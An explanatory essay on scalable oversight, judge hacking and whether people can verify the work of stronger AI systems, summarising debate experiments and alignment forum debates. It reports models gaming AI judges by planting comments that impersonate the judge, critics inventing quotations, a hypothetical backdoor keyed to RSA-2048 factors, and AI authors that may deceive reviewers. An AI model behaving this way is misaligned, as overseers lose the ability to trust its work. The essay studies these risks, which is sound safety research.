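In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied how the success of oversight changes as the gap in ability between the overseer and the model it oversees widens. They had many models play four games, including debate, and rated them on the Elo scale used in chess. They then estimated how often a chain of overseers would succeed if each one, once trusted, helped to oversee a slightly stronger model. For a total gap of 400 points, which would make the stronger chess player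 a ten-to-one favourite, they estimated a success rate of 51.7% for debate and between 9.4% and 13.5% for the other three games.

The debate figure looks much better than it is, because a judge who tosses a coin is right 50% of the time, whereas random players almost never win the other three games. One hopeful result is that more capable models were better judges but not better at winning debates. That pattern may not hold if the models are trained, since the researchers only prompted them to play their parts.

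### Judging answers that training has shaped

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small models on school maths problems, rewarding them when an AI judge, working without help, accepted their solutions. The judges accepted more and more answers, but the models' accuracy on new problems rose by no more than four percentage points in any of the 12 combinations of model and judge. With the smaller model, a judge with 1.5 billion parameters eventually lost about 98% of its initial ability to reject wrong answers, while a judge with 7 billion lost 37%.

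The damage followed the judge's own accuracy more closely than the gap between judge and model. If that holds generally, AI assistance that improves the evaluator would help even while the system being judged improves. But 12 combinations were too few to separate the two explanations, and even the larger judge's acceptance of the smaller model's wrong answers rose from 16% to 47%.

*Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026), by the research group Arcadia Alignment, came closest to testing the example of an evaluator choosing among candidates. The group had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write many solutions to each problem and a weaker model, the judge, score them. On coding problems, picking the judge's favourite of 20 solutions instead of taking a single solution raised the judge's approval but lowered accuracy, as point 20 would predict. When the judge also saw a critique of each solution,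 the drop in accuracy disappeared. On a set of visual puzzles, however, picking the judge's favourite improved accuracy by about 20 points even without a critic, so selecting for a weak judge's approval does not always reduce accuracy.

Choosing the most effective critiques instead of just any critiques made no detectable difference. The group suggests that its search may have been too small for a stronger critic to matter. The main experiments also used 28 problems, so they could easily have missed a modest effect.

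In the most informative experiment so far, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style maths problems. The judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, was not trained. In the baseline, the judge saw only the model's solution. In the debate version, the same model also learned to act as a critic, arguing that the solution was wrong. The solver's reward was the share of eight judge votes it won, and the critic's reward was the remaining share. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure results, except in one comparison run that trained directly on correctness.

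Accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% without a critic, 74.7% with one and 77.3% with training on the true answers. Debate closed about 45% of the small gap between training without a critic and training on the true answers. The larger difference came later in training. Without a critic, accuracy fell while the judge's approval kept rising, and by 30% of the way through, about 90% of the solver's answers contained comments impersonating the judge. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak. This stability is important in fields with no answer key, where developers would not know when to stop training.

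This is evidence for Christiano's side, and it also weakens the complaint that such schemes are too complicated to build. But in early runs without a word limit, the critic won almost every debate by writing at length, because the judge favoured long critiques. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this, but Kenton and colleagues think that training on debate will probably lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players. When they weakened the judge, the critic began inventing quotations from the solver. Giving the solver a chance to reply undid part of the damage.

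They also found, in preliminary runs, that using untrained critics worked no better than using no critic. This seems to conflict with Arcadia Alignment's result, but both may be right. An ordinary critique could be enough when a system picks from 20 answers, but not when it has a whole training run to learn what the judge will miss.

The judge was always an AI model, and it started out about as good at the problems as the model it was judging. A person overseeing a far more capable system would face a wider gap in ability and different blind spots. Another test suggests that a capable critic may not be enough. The critic learned to classify solutions accurately when the researchers rewarded it for doing so, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict.

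## Where do the two sides locate their disagreement?

The most direct exchange about rater error took place in the comments on Yudkowsky's list. One commenter agreed that point 20 describes a big problem in deciding what to train an AI for, but thought research already offered promising fixes, such as using models to amplify and improve human feedback. The commenter based this hope on P ≠ NP, reasoning that proofs are easier to check than to write. Another participant defended point 20, replying that with a flawed rater, a more powerful search "blows up the P part of the system."

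P contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, and NP contains the problems for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Most specialists believe that some problems in NP are not in P, which would mean that finding a solution can be far harder than checking one. But the definition of NP assumes a checker that never makes a mistake.

Suppose a wedding planner has to seat 100 guests at ten tables of ten so that nobody sits with someone they have quarrelled with. Finding a plan may take an enormous search, but the planner can check one just by going down the list of quarrels. If the list is complete, the planner can accept any plan that passes, however powerful the computer that found it.

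Suppose the checker's list of quarrels omits one pair. When quarrels are rare, a plan that passes will put that pair at the same table only about one time in eleven, so the omission does little harm. But if there are so many quarrels that no plan can satisfy them all, any plan that passes must seat that pair together, even if nobody intends to exploit the omission. The checker has the same flaw in both cases, but it matters more in the second because the real task is harder.

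A third participant interpreted the reply in much the same way. On this reading, people can trust whatever passes the checks, however much computing power the search uses, but only if the checks have no flaws. Otherwise they can't, because the proposer may have searched a space unimaginably large by the rater's standards. The checks are the proposer's real specification, whatever the rater had in mind.

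The first commenter answered that developers can reduce raters' errors by splitting a rating task into parts and giving raters critiques written by models. As models learn from fewer examples, developers can also rely more on skilled, carefully vetted raters. These measures would all leave fewer errors for AI systems to exploit, but the commenter didn't explain how much the errors have to be reduced.

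The two also disagreed about how much time there would be to improve the raters. The first commenter wanted developers to raise the stakes and the AI's autonomy gradually, with each system helping people supervise the next. The defender of point 20 asked what a cautious developer would achieve before Facebook AI Research destroyed the world six months later. The first commenter listed alignment and safety research, regulatory bodies and monitoring systems. The third participant doubted that abilities always grow gradually. A network can memorize a multiplication table entry by entry, but once it learns a general method, it may suddenly multiply many new pairs of numbers correctly. An evaluator calibrated on the earlier system could then be out of date.

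Some findings in machine learning seem to favour the optimists where raters are merely careless. Networks can learn to read handwritten digits from training data with twenty noisy labels for every correct one, provided that no single wrong label is as common as the right one. If the noise falls evenly on all ten digits, a picture of a seven gets the right label about 14% of the time and each wrong label less than 10% of the time. Point 20, however, concerns raters who share a misconception. If most labelers called a certain kind of seven a one, the network would learn to do the same.

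### Can an imperfect evaluator still help?

Christiano and John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, had already argued about this in a 2022 thread on Jan Leike's essay *A Minimal Viable Product for Alignment*. The essay proposed building an AI just good enough at alignment research to help solve the rest of the problem. They disagreed partly about whether evaluation helps before it is nearly perfect.

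Wentworth asked readers to imagine all possible ten-page documents and pick out those that a human evaluator would consider good alignment proposals. Only some of these are good. Being good is a complicated extra requirement, and each such requirement enormously reduces the number of candidates in a large space. He concluded that proposals that merely look good vastly outnumber those that also are good. He thought that giving the evaluator some assistance did not change the argument much.

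Christiano's answer depended on how long the evaluation lasts. He agreed that in a short evaluation it is easier to fool people than to do good work. In a long one, where equally well-informed critics can point out holes, he thought doing good work would quickly become the easier way to pass, though this would vary with the type of work.

An example helps show what divides them. Suppose one proposal in 1,000 is sound, and an evaluator approves every sound proposal but also 1 in 100 of the unsound ones. About 9% of the approved proposals are then sound, up from 0.1% of all proposals. That is a ninety-fold improvement, but most approved proposals are still unsound. For 90% of approved proposals to be sound, the evaluator would have to approve only about 1 in 9,000 unsound ones.

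This evaluator would be very useful to a research group that can test the ideas it approves. Eleven approved ideas would contain about one sound idea on average, and the group could find it by experiment. The same evaluator would be disastrous for someone who has to stake everything on one approved proposal. Christiano usually has the research group's situation in mind, as his examples from research suggest. Yudkowsky is usually thinking of the single proposal, because he thinks alignment must succeed on the first critical try. They could agree on the evaluator's error rate and still disagree about whether it is good enough.

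Wentworth's argument is weaker as a prediction about trained systems, because they don't draw documents at random. A model that has learned from good research will write sound proposals far more often than chance. But training on approval also shifts its output towards whatever the evaluator approves, so his argument can't be dismissed just because real proposals aren't random. The important quantity is the ratio of sound proposals to convincing unsound ones in the trained model's output, which can't be determined by counting all possible documents.

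### "Easier" does not mean "easy"

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth traced most of the difference between his expectations and Christiano's to a single assumption about how easy it is to verify solutions. As he understood it, Christiano believes that it is generally easy, which would make it reasonable to hand difficult work to AI systems and inspect the results. Wentworth doubted that checking is so easy, partly because people buy products with serious faults that they never notice.

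Some people objected that this misdescribes Christiano, who claimed that verification is easier than generation. That comparison can be true even when both tasks are very hard. If an alignment proposal takes 100 years of expert work to produce and ten years to check, checking is ten times easier, but a developer with six months still can't do it. The objection is fair to Christiano's wording in Disagreement 19, but it also makes that disagreement a weaker reason for hope. A developer needs to know whether people can check the work reliably in the time they have, and the comparison alone doesn't settle that.

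The third participant in the exchange under Yudkowsky's list similarly expected checking AI work to be only slightly better than doing the work unaided. They were optimistic about human scientists using software to look for a cure for cancer, but pretty pessimistic about them checking the work of an artificial scientist. Scientists who use software still choose the hypotheses and understand why each step was taken, while those checking an artificial scientist have to reconstruct this from a finished product.

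Who did a piece of work may matter as much to evaluating it as how difficult the work is. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, asked Yudkowsky how long he would need to safely evaluate a textbook on aligning AGI if an AGI had spent a year writing it. Yudkowsky thought no amount of time would be enough. Ngo then asked about a book that represented a given amount of Yudkowsky's own labour. Yudkowsky replied that if he knew aligned people had written it, he would gather a team to put it into practice, and that understanding it well enough to do so would be much the same as verifying it. He thought most of the remaining doubt was about where the book came from, and that reading the book could not resolve it because a hostile author might be smart enough to slip things past him.

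Yudkowsky can accept that people often check each other's work successfully, since his objection concerns work by a smarter author who may want to deceive the reviewers. Christiano's evidence comes mostly from ordinary research and development, where reviewers look for honest mistakes, so he needs other grounds for his reply to the problem of deception. He relies mainly on critics trained to expose what a reviewer would miss, and on his expectation in Disagreement 25 that AI can become very good at research before it becomes very good at manipulation.

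The gap between checking and producing can even help a deceptive system. Another commenter on the list argued that because some conditions are easier to verify than to satisfy, adversarial training can never guarantee that a model is not deceptive. In adversarial training, developers search for inputs that make a model misbehave and then train the misbehaviour away. Suppose a model behaves well unless its input contains the prime factors of RSA-2048, the very large number from the earlier example about debate. The model can check the factors with one multiplication, but the developers can't produce them, so they can't trigger the bad behaviour in a test. This rules out a guarantee based on testing inputs alone. Developers might still find the hidden rule by looking inside the model, and the example doesn't show that training is likely to produce such a rule.

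### Training an AI to judge better than its trainers

By 2025, discussion had moved to AI systems that would do safety research. Josh Clymer's *How might we safely pass the buck to AI?* considers when developers could responsibly hand that work over. Yudkowsky asked in the comments how people who can't tell good alignment arguments from bad ones could train an AI whose alignment arguments deserve their trust.

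Yudkowsky illustrated the problem with Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research. He imagined that in 2020 it wanted an AI that would honestly tell it if its expectation of AGI around 2050 had no good basis, but could train the AI only on material the funder had produced. He wanted a simple principle that would explain how the AI could learn to contradict its trainers where they were wrong. Otherwise, he thought, the result would be "garbage in, garbage out".

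Clymer agreed that training an AI to tell its developers what they want to hear would not work. The AI would have to generalize from a weak training signal and make better judgments than the people who supplied it. This is possible in principle, just as a student taught arithmetic by someone who often makes mistakes on long sums can learn the method and correct the teacher. In safety research, developers would hope that an AI trained to reason carefully on questions they can check would reason just as carefully on questions they can't.

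Good results on checkable questions would not show that this had happened, because an AI could get them either by giving true answers or by giving the answers people would give. Christiano notes this ambiguity in a footnote and expects training to favour the second kind of AI. The two differ only on questions the examiners get wrong, which are the ones where developers need help and can't score the answers. On this point Christiano is closer to Yudkowsky than to anyone who assumes that good reasoning will carry over by itself.

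Developers can look for signs of which way a model generalizes. They could train it with raters who know little about a subject, ask it questions that those raters predictably get wrong, and have experts score the answers. If the model's answers matched the experts' views rather than the raters', that would be some evidence for Clymer's approach. But the model might not generalize the same way once it knew more than any expert.

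The argument continued in the discussion of *reevaluating agi ruin in 2026* (2026), where one participant complains that few concrete proposals for aligning superintelligent systems are free of known catastrophic flaws. The participant describes Anthropic's plan as throwing every available method at its models and hoping that this is enough by the time one of them can start a cycle of AI systems improving AI, partly by inventing new alignment methods. If that is accurate, Yudkowsky's question to Clymer applies directly, since people would have to decide whether to trust those new methods. The participant also says many people have noticed what others call "apparent-success-seeking" in current frontier models, a tendency to aim for work that looks successful. Users' impressions don't show how common this behaviour is or whether rater error caused it, but it is what point 20 would lead one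 to expect.

### Checking AI work in mathematics and programming

Mathematics provides some of the strongest support for Christiano's comparison. A single counterexample, 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵, refutes the claim that four fifth powers of positive whole numbers never add up to another fifth power.

Trying every set of four numbers below 144 would mean testing about 18 million combinations, but anyone with a calculator can check this one in a few minutes. With longer sums and larger numbers, the work of searching grows far faster than the work of checking.

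Rater error hardly matters when someone can check a counterexample by arithmetic. Anyone can repeat the calculation, a computer can do it without knowing who found the counterexample, and a deceptive author cannot change the result. This is close to the perfect checker that the argument from P and NP requires. People can therefore safely use a very capable AI for this kind of problem even if they don't understand how it found the answer, which is an exception to the pessimism in Yudkowsky's points 29 and 30. No comparable calculation can check a plan to prevent a dangerous AI from being built.

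Programming is a less clear case. Suppose a firm's developers use AI to write twice as many code changes, and the share that the firm later reverses does not rise. If reviewers were missing a larger proportion of serious faults, one might expect that share to rise.

That would be encouraging, but weaker evidence than it first appears. With twice as many changes and the same share reversed, the firm would have to reverse twice as many mistakes. More importantly, a firm reverses a change only after somebody notices a problem, so the figure excludes faults that reviewers, automated tests and users all miss, which are the faults point 20 is about. Wen and colleagues could detect such faults in their programming experiment only because they knew which programs were correct.

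Unlike a judge of safety arguments, programmers can also run the code, watch it in use and undo a change that causes trouble. An argument that a powerful AI will remain safe is about situations that people have not yet put it in, some of which they could not safely create. If that AI also wrote the argument and has a reason to mislead, its good behaviour so far is weak evidence, since it could behave well until its checkers approved the argument.
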